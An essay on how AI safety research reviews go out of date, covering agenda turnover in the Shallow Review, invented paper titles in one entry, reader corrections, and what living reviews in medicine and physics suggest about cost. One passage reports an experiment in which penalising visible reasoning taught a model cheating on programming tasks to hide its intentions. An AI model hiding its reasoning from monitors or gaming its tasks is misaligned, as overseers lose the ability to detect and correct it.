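| A clear successor | 24 | "Social-instinct AGI" became "Brainlike-AGI Safety"; two plans for AI with mathematical guarantees merged; tests of capabilities split into several entries |
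| Possibly part of a broader entry | 7 | Two groups that study cooperation between AI systems |
| No successor | 17 | Shard theory, which models an agent as a bundle of influences; cyborgism, which pairs researchers with language models |

If N of the 48 agendas survive after two years, and agendas drop out at a constant rate, half of them will be gone after

t = 2 ln 2 / ln(48/N)

years. Counting only clear successors, N is 24 and t is 2.0 years. Counting the doubtful cases as well, N is 31 and t is 3.2 years. The first year's loss of ten agendas gives about 3.0 years, which is in the same range.

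In 2023 Leech wrote that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field. At the rates above, between 18% and 34% of agendas would still be live after five years, so either he exaggerated slightly or turnover was faster in the field's early years.

These figures describe the list, not the research. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts, was in the 2023 edition but missing from the 2024 edition when it came out, although he was still working on the same agenda. Arb Research warns that a paper's or researcher's absence from the list is not strong evidence about their relevance.

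Two of the ten agendas that lost their entries in the 2024 review were back a year later. One was Anthropic's plan to make models write out their reasoning and use it for oversight, which the 2024 review listed among agendas without public outputs that year. The subject returned in 2025 as "chain of thought monitoring", with 17 papers and posts. A reader who had dismissed it in 2024 would have missed one of the most active areas of 2025.

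The 2023 description of that agenda was also outdated in proposing to "give negative reward for dangerous-seeming reasoning". The OpenAI experiment on cheating in programming tasks later found that such a penalty taught the model to hide its intentions. A student who relied on the old entry would have found a promising subject but also a method that backfires.

The bigger problem with an old list is that it lacks new agendas. In February 2025, two months after the 2024 edition, researchers reported emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow antisocial task makes it misbehave much more generally. The agenda had 17 papers and posts by the end of November, but the *Shallow Review* didn't list it until 17 December. If papers appear evenly through the year, the average delay before they are listed is about six and a half months.

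The listed contacts stay current longer for some agendas than for others. Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth appear under their own theoretical agendas in all three editions. But the 2023 entry for OpenAI's Superalignment team named Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who both left the company in May 2024. Those contacts went out of date even though the team was large, with about 30 people and $100 million worth of computing power by the entry's estimate. A newcomer should check who is still on a company team before writing to anyone, even if the list is only six months old.

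### Invented titles in the AE Studio entry

AE Studio is a design consultancy that also tries out neglected ideas in alignment research. Soon after the 2025 edition appeared, someone from the company commented that none of the three titles listed as its work, including "Learning Representations of Alignment", belonged to a real paper or post. The links were correct but led to work with other titles. The only critique listed in the entry, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", did not seem to exist. Its web address contained the words "slug" and "example", as a placeholder would.

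The commenter suspected that a language model had made up the titles, wondered how many other sections had the same problem, and listed three real papers. The writers don't seem to have replied in the thread. When another reader asked how much of the review they had written with AI, the writers said it was "written entirely by us" and pointed to their description of how they had used language models.

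According to that account, the models helped crawl websites, extract details such as titles, filter and sort links, and format the final text. Arb Research says that each model had one simple task at a time and that people closely watched and reviewed the results.

The two statements are compatible, since a person can write the descriptions while a program fills in the titles. The correct links suggest that a model introduced the error while extracting or tidying the details of real papers. This doesn't explain the critique, whose address was also false. Whatever the cause, the review of the results failed, because anyone who opened the four links would have seen the problem.

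Four false items among about 800 links means an error rate of at least 0.5%. The rate could be higher because AE Studio's staff knew their own papers and had a reason to look at the entry, while nobody in the thread reports checking the rest of the list the same way. A newcomer should open a paper before citing it from the *Shallow Review*, even when the title sounds right.

Mistakes in the series also come from sources other than language models. In 2023, Leech expected his first edition to still contain more than ten inaccurate claims after its reviewers had commented on it.

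### What readers corrected

The comments made the warning and the real papers visible at once, even without a reply. If Arb had published the review only as a PDF, AE Studio could have sent a private email, but other readers would have learnt of the error only if a new version came out. However, the 2025 edition also exists as a website, a spreadsheet and a data repository, and people who use those instead of the post may never see the comments.

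The process worked better in the discussion of the 2024 edition. After Byrnes pointed out that the review had left him out, the writers added a section on his work. Alex Altair, who leads a small theoretical project, gave its new name, named a missing colleague and offered a better estimate of its size, and one of the writers confirmed the changes. Other readers found a duplicate entry in the spreadsheet and a link to a critique that its author had apparently deleted.

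The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety did not accept every suggestion. One reader wanted a critique of AI with mathematical guarantees removed because the critique gave no reasons. The review kept it and added the reader's objection in a footnote, so a newcomer can read both opinions.

The same reader pointed out that another supposed critique of that agenda was really a summary of it, and noted that he was copying his comment from the 2023 edition. The mistake had survived into the next edition even though he had already reported it. Comments on an annual review are easy to lose because the writers start a new post each year and have to carry the corrections over themselves.

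Most of the useful corrections came from people checking their own entries. This works well for a small group whose members read LessWrong, but less well for a subject such as the routine training of commercial models, because no one is responsible for how the review describes it. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people at many companies do this training. University researchers who don't follow LessWrong are also less likely to notice a mistake about themselves.

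### The plan for a real-time version

A reader of the 2024 edition asked how it could become more of a "living document". He suggested keeping it on GitHub, a site where programmers edit shared files, so that researchers could propose changes to their own entries and everyone could see the edit history. The 2025 edition's data and collection program are on GitHub, which makes such a system possible. Someone would still have to judge the proposed changes, especially since researchers have an interest in making their own agendas look good.

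In a comment on the 2025 edition, a reader offered to help with future ways of presenting the review. One of the writers replied that they were "thinking of making it real-time rather than annual" and would talk "once we've recovered". A year later, no real-time version seems to have appeared.

The Shallow Review expects to outgrow its present format. With the field growing at about 20% a year, it predicts that a list this detailed will eventually be too much to compile by hand, even with the help of language models. At that rate, 800 links would become about 960 in 2026 and 2,000 in 2030.

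A real-time version would get new papers to readers sooner, but it would not fix every problem with the annual one. A program could add a paper on emergent misalignment within a day, but someone who knows the field would still have to decide whether a dozen such papers form a new agenda, or whether an old one has ended. The team's attempt to automate the classification went badly. The yearly rewrite also makes the writers reconsider every heading. If they had only added papers, they might never have replaced the entries named after groups with entries named after methods.

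Changing the headings often would also cause trouble, because people who cite an agenda or build a reading list on it need it to stay in one place. A sensible compromise would be to add papers continuously and revise the agendas once a year, listing what each old heading became. The 2025 edition explains its main changes but has no such list, so the count of surviving agendas above depends on judgement.

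### Other resources that promise to stay current

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database that collects descriptions of AI risks from published classifications. It began in August 2024 with 777 risks from 43 documents, and by the end of 2025 it had more than 1,700 from 74. Its maintainers add documents in batches and have mostly kept the same categories, so comparing two versions of it is much easier than comparing two editions of the *Shallow Review*. But the database records what people have said about risks, so a newcomer can't infer from a longer list that any particular risk has become more likely.

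AISafety.info, which the science communicator Rob Miles founded, has short answers to common questions about AI risk. Volunteers can revise one answer without changing the others, so the site needs no annual edition. In the comments on the 2025 *Shallow Review*, a reader listed the site among projects that people could join without an admissions process. The site's format suits basic concepts, which change slowly, better than the latest experiments.

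The online paper list that Rai and colleagues keep beside their survey can grow in the same piecemeal way.

Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk and related subjects, has not been actively maintained since May 2026, according to a notice on the site. The annual review of AI safety research that a writer called Larks published for donors ended earlier, in 2021, and by 2023 Leech was referring to "the late Larks reviews".

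There is little public evidence about why such projects stop. Larks's review depended on one person, and the *Shallow Review* depends on a small team that needed to recover after its last edition. The team's grants have so far paid for one edition at a time. Projects like these could end because somebody changed jobs, even if readers still found them useful.

If the maintainers stop updating a review, the year in an annual edition's title still shows its age, so anyone who opens the 2025 *Shallow Review* in 2028 will know that it is three years old. An abandoned live page can look just as it did when its maintainers updated it every week, unless they leave a notice like the one on Longterm Wiki.

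## Living reviews in medicine and physics, and what one would cost in AI safety

In a living review, researchers state in advance how and when they will add new evidence after publication. Medical researchers proposed the method in 2014 and have since counted how often teams kept to it. Some physicists have been revising published reviews since 1998. Experience in both fields gives an idea of whether a living review of AI safety would stay current and how much work it would take.

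### How a living systematic review works

Elliott, Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Living Systematic Reviews*, proposed continuously updated reviews because existing reviews lagged far behind the research. They cite an analysis of research on brain and spinal injuries that found median delays of 2.5 to 6.5 years between a study's publication and its appearance in a review. They wanted teams to work on updates continuously, with moderate effort, instead of in occasional bursts.

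Cochrane (2019) turned the proposal into detailed guidance for its own reviewers:

1. The team writes a protocol that fixes the question, the kinds of study it will accept and the rules for everything that follows.
2. It publishes an ordinary systematic review, called the baseline, from an up-to-date search.
3. Each month it repeats the search of the main databases and trial registers. It can search other sources less often.
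4. At least two people screen the results, and the team extracts data from the studies that qualify.
5. The team tells readers each month what it found, and publishes a new version when the evidence meets a rule in the protocol.
6. It ends the updates when a condition in the protocol is met, for example when the answer is unlikely to change.

The most important rule in a living review is when to rewrite it, because a full rewrite every month is too much work. Cochrane prefers teams to rewrite when new evidence is likely to change the conclusions. If a monthly search finds nothing, the editors only change the search date. If it finds a study that is unlikely to change the conclusions, they tell readers that the study is waiting to be added. If it finds one that probably will change them, the team starts a full update and continues the monthly searches while writing it. On subjects with a great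 many new studies, a team can instead rewrite at fixed intervals, such as every four months.

Living reviews have no agreed threshold for what counts as an important change. A team might count a reversal in the direction of an effect, a newly discovered serious harm, or a change in how certain the evidence is. Elliott and colleagues suggest matching peer review to the size of the change, so that a new search date needs no review, a minor addition needs only an editor, and a changed conclusion goes back to reviewers.

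Frequent updates also create a statistical problem. Suppose a drug has no effect, and a team tests for one at the usual 5% level in each of ten versions. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The real figure is lower because each version reuses most of the earlier data, but it is still well above 5%. Teams can correct for this with stricter thresholds or Bayesian methods, which combine new data with prior expectations. Most AI safety surveys would have this problem only if they began keeping a running comparison of methods.

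### When a review should be living

Cochrane requires a living review to meet three conditions. The question must be a priority for decision-makers, the existing evidence must be uncertain, and new evidence that could change the conclusions must be on its way. A review can leave living mode once it no longer meets these conditions. They come from *Living systematic review* (2017), in which Elliott, Synnot and colleagues expected the method to be most useful where research moves quickly and may change policy or practice.

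Some questions in AI safety clearly qualify for a living review. Whether sparse autoencoders are better than simpler tools is one, because the answer has already changed Google DeepMind's priorities, specialists still disagree about it, and new papers keep appearing. Many entries in the *Shallow Review* don't, though. A theoretical agenda with one or two researchers may produce only a few papers a year, so its readers would gain little from monthly searches.

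Cochrane also asks teams whether they have a project manager, a search specialist and at least two people to screen papers every month, and whether they would hand the review over to another team if they could no longer maintain it. The small team behind the *Shallow Review* would currently have trouble meeting these requirements.

### How often teams kept their promises

*Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined the 25 living reviews that Cochrane had published on Covid-19. By June 2023, 13 had received no updates, eight had received one and four had received at least two. Six reviews were on a fixed schedule of updates every four to six months, but only one team kept to it.

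Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, found 97 living reviews on Covid-19, from Cochrane and elsewhere, and updates to 34 of them by November 2022. Some of the 97 were only months old. Among the 59 that had first appeared before July 2021, 29 had an update, or about half. (The paper's half-yearly counts add up to 40 updated reviews instead of 34, so these shares are approximate.)

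| Sample | Source | Updated at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 25 Cochrane living reviews on Covid-19 | De Silva and colleagues | 48% |
| 97 living reviews on Covid-19 | Heron and colleagues | 35% |
| 64 living reviews on Covid-19 | Chen and colleagues, cited by De Silva and colleagues | About 24% |
| 213 living reviews on all subjects | Zheng and colleagues, cited by De Silva and colleagues | 38% |
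| 682 ordinary Cochrane reviews from 2010 | *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* | 43% |

The ordinary reviews had at least six years to be updated, while the living Covid-19 reviews had about three at most. The living reviews were therefore probably updated sooner, but many were maintained no better than reviews that had never promised updates.

*The life and death of living systematic reviews* (Akl, El Khoury and colleagues, 2023) covers 76 living reviews published up to April 2021, most of them on Covid-19. The median review had two versions, and the most frequently updated had 19. *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews*, which describes a sample of the same size, reports that the 279 publications included 31 protocols, so some reviews with two "versions" had only a protocol and a first edition, with no updates.

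Teams typically took 12% longer than planned between versions, so a four-month interval became about four and a half months. But of the 19 reviews that had both a planned interval and at least one update, eight had gone more than three times the planned interval without another update. Under the rule in *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews*, a survey protocol, those eight were no longer living. None of the 76 reviews had a retirement notice. Many teams seem to have updated nearly on schedule and then stopped without telling readers.

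Of the 12 reviews in the Cochrane sample that were updated, six reported changed conclusions, two reported unchanged conclusions and four did not report whether their conclusions had changed. By comparison, conclusions changed in only 8 of 204 updates of ordinary Cochrane reviews. Twelve reviews is a small sample, and treatments for a new disease are an extreme case, but the difference supports Cochrane's advice to reserve living reviews for unsettled questions.

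### Why the updates stopped

De Silva and colleagues checked 16 reviews of treatment or prevention against a list of 241 relevant trials and found that 119 were missing, nearly all because they came out after the review team had finished searching. Of these, 69 came out after the latest version of the review and 49 while that version was with the editors. There was only one that the review team's own search should have found.

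Six authors, who had worked on 14 of the 25 reviews, explained in interviews what went wrong. Their ordinary work resumed as the pandemic eased, and some lost their funding. Poor studies multiplied faster than good ones, and one team retired its review because new studies kept repeating the same work. Cochrane's editors also became slower, and one author complained that "by the time it gets published, it's out of date again". Of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021, the editors published 18 within three months. They published none of the 13 later submissions that quickly.

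Several authors believed their conclusions were still correct and no update was necessary, but they had no simple way to say so in Cochrane's online library. Only one of the 20 reviews still labelled as living told readers about studies found after publication. De Silva and colleagues call a review that is living in name only a "zombie". All three of them support the method and two helped develop Cochrane's guidance, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failures.

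Heron and colleagues describe how the workload grew in their review of Covid-19 infections without symptoms. Their search in March 2020 produced 89 records to screen, and the one in February 2021 produced 4,213. The core team of seven could not keep up and recruited 20 volunteers, who each agreed to work at least three hours a month.

Some teams have kept updating their living reviews. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pan American Health Organization updated its review of Covid-19 treatments 48 times, and that the review grew from 44 trials to 924. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes a Cochrane review of electronic cigarettes for quitting smoking. Its team updated the search 30 times and published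 three full updates of the review.

The closest medical example to AI safety is a living review of software that extracts data from research papers, because much of the literature it covers is about machine learning and some of it appears on arXiv. Schmidt and colleagues originally used a program to collect new references every day for the review, *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*. As the program aged, its results began to differ from those of a manual search, so the team stopped using it. They still search arXiv but now screen the results once a year. A living AI safety review that depended on a custom program would need somebody to maintain the program as well as the text.

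### Two models from physics

*Living Reviews in Relativity* began in 1998 at the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics in Germany. The journal publishes long review articles by specialists and encourages them to revise their articles as the field changes. Clifford Will, for example, published a review of experimental tests of general relativity in 2001 and new versions in 2006 and 2014.

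In a revision of this kind, Will could reconsider which experiments mattered and what they implied for rival theories, and rewrite the argument accordingly. But the gaps between his versions were five and eight years, and the 2014 version came out a year before detectors first recorded gravitational waves. The journal depends on a few busy experts being willing to revise their old work.

The HEP ML Living Review, by contrast, is a GitHub list of papers on machine learning in particle physics, sorted by topic. Particle physicists Matthew Feickert and Benjamin Nachman described it in 2021 as nearly comprehensive. Anyone can propose an addition or correction, and the maintainers decide whether to accept it. This splits the work into small pieces, and authors have a reason to add their own papers.

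This keeps the coverage current, so newcomers can find last month's papers there, but they have to judge for themselves which of two conflicting results to believe. The maintainers warn that listing a paper does not endorse it, and they refer readers to ordinary reviews for explanations.

AI safety already has resources like the second model, including the paper list that Rai and colleagues keep alongside their interpretability survey, but nothing quite like the first. *Open Problems* could have followed the first model, since several of its authors produced the later evidence against its claims, but TMLR's rules on changes after publication are an obstacle.

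### What an AI safety version would cost

The 2025 *Shallow Review* has 74 research agendas, and its writers spent about two hours on each, or about 148 hours in total. Rewriting every entry from scratch would take about 592 hours a year if done quarterly and 1,776 if done monthly, which is slightly more than one person's full-time working year.

That is too pessimistic, because nobody needs to reread last month's papers. A better estimate separates the time spent on new papers, which is the same however often the writers visit an entry, from the time they need for each visit. The yearly total is

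H = n(r + kc)

where n is the number of entries, r is the yearly reading time for each entry, k is the number of passes a year and c is the time for one visit. Suppose the original two hours consist of an hour and a half of reading and half an hour of checking and rewriting. Monthly updates would then take 74 × (1.5 + 12 × 0.5) = 555 hours a year.

The figures below are an illustration, not a budget. The last two rows adjust the second row's result. The first of them assumes that AI saves three quarters of the work, and the other assumes that the writers work without AI but spend five times as long, so that they can assess results as well as list them.

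| Assumption | Annual | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers start every entry afresh, at two hours each | 148 hours | 592 hours | 1,776 hours |
| Writers read only new papers, with half an hour for each visit | 148 hours | 259 hours | 555 hours |
| The same, with AI saving 75% of the time | 37 hours | 65 hours | 139 hours |
| The same without AI, but with five times the effort | 740 hours | 1,295 hours | 2,775 hours |

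At $100 an hour, the monthly version in the second row would cost about $55,000 a year, and the one with proper assessments about $280,000. These estimates leave out the initial search, the website and the time of the 60 or so people asked to comment on the 2025 edition. They also assume that the field doesn't grow. If the work grew by 20% a year, the monthly version's 555 hours a year would become almost 1,400 after five years.

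The saving from AI is the least certain assumption. Natarajan and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could have cut the work of screening titles and abstracts by 65–85% in one living review without losing any study the reviewers eventually accepted. But screening is only part of the job, and of the 34 automated tools in another set of studies they describe, only one helped with publishing an update. Current models can do much more than GPT-4o, including reading whole papers and drafting revised entries. A 75% saving over the whole job is therefore plausible, but the medical studies don't test it.

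Some of the saved time should go into checking. Spending two minutes on each of the 800 or so links in the 2025 edition would take about 27 hours, and would have exposed the invented titles in the AE Studio entry.

Medical workloads suggest that a full living systematic review of every agenda would be infeasible without a great deal of help from AI. *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* (Millard, Synnot and colleagues, 2019), cited by Natarajan and colleagues, describes pilot reviews on which authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours a month. At the upper end, one author would spend 384 hours a year on a single question, and 74 such questions would occupy about 17 people full time. A team could more easily keep living reviews of a handful of disputed questions and a plain list for the rest.

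A monthly list would cost little by the standards of a large funder. Experience with living reviews in medicine suggests that the harder part would be finding people who still want to do the work in the third year, and paying them for more than one edition at a time.

### Credit for authors

Academics get more credit for a new paper than for maintaining an old one. This is a serious objection to living reviews, since several of the Covid-19 teams lost interest even though their subject was urgent. One author told De Silva and colleagues that others had used the reviews "as just another study".

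Journals can help by treating a major update as a new publication. PLOS, for example, gives each major update a new DOI, so its authors can list it on a CV, while minor updates appear as comments on the earlier version. Elliott and colleagues propose listing people who no longer contribute enough as former contributors instead of authors. Heron and colleagues advise teams to agree on such rules at the start, and their own review listed the contributions of people who had dropped out.

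These rules divide credit fairly but create little of it, so a doctoral student in AI safety would probably still gain more from writing a new survey. Paying a maintainer would solve the problem more directly, and the maintainer wouldn't have to be someone looking for an academic job.

### Citing a text that changes

If a lawyer cites a live page for the claim that a safeguard works, and the writers later reverse the claim, the citation will look wrong. Elliott and colleagues answer that readers can cite a version number and the date they read the page. This works only if the old version remains available.

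Heron and colleagues note that *The BMJ* keeps one DOI for all versions of a living review and adds a note explaining how to find earlier ones, while Cochrane puts the update number in the DOI. GitHub records every edit to a list like the one in particle physics. Tracking versions is therefore technically easy, and readers of AI safety surveys already have to do it with arXiv preprints, which often have several versions.

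Readers also need to know what changed. A short note such as "we no longer consider this method a leading one" would help more than a new date. During the pandemic, the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published short alerts when a review's conclusions stayed the same and longer updates when they changed.

### A framing that survives every update

A living review can keep its details current and still be organized around the wrong question. If Sharkey and colleagues had made *Open Problems* a living review in January 2025, monthly searches for work on sparse dictionary learning would have found DeepMind's negative results within weeks, as long as they covered company blogs. The same searches could easily have missed the later evidence for neurons, because the authors had already dismissed neurons and would have had no reason to search for them. A recent date at the top might even have made readers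 trust the old framing more.

Cochrane requires teams to decide in advance when they will review their methods, including the search. A team writing an AI safety review could schedule this check every year and invite an outside critic to suggest missing topics. That would reduce the problem, but the team would still choose the critic and decide what to do with the advice.

Some Covid-19 reviewers said the treatments they were tracking had become clinically irrelevant. More trials would not have made those reviews useful again, so the teams needed a way to stop updating them.

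### Questions too loose for fixed rules

The objection most specific to AI safety is that its questions don't suit fixed inclusion rules. A reviewer asking "Does this drug reduce deaths from Covid-19?" knows which trials to accept, but two careful reviewers asking "Is interpretability making progress?" could disagree about almost every paper.

A team can often narrow a loose question. For example, it could ask whether classifiers built on sparse autoencoders detect harmful prompts better than plain probes on the same model. It would accept any experiment that trains both on the same data and tests them on kinds of prompt not in that data, even if the experiment was published only on a website. It would rewrite its conclusion if, say, two independent groups found the opposite on recent models.

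Even medical reviews have to adjust their questions. Heron and colleagues revised their protocol through seven versions and narrowed its scope as the literature grew. The studies also disagreed more with each update, so in the last two versions the team reported a range instead of a single estimate for how many infections cause no symptoms. They point out that a team can narrow its question without changing the original search but must search again to widen it. An AI safety team that began with sparse autoencoders and later wanted to include neurons would have to search the literature it had skipped.
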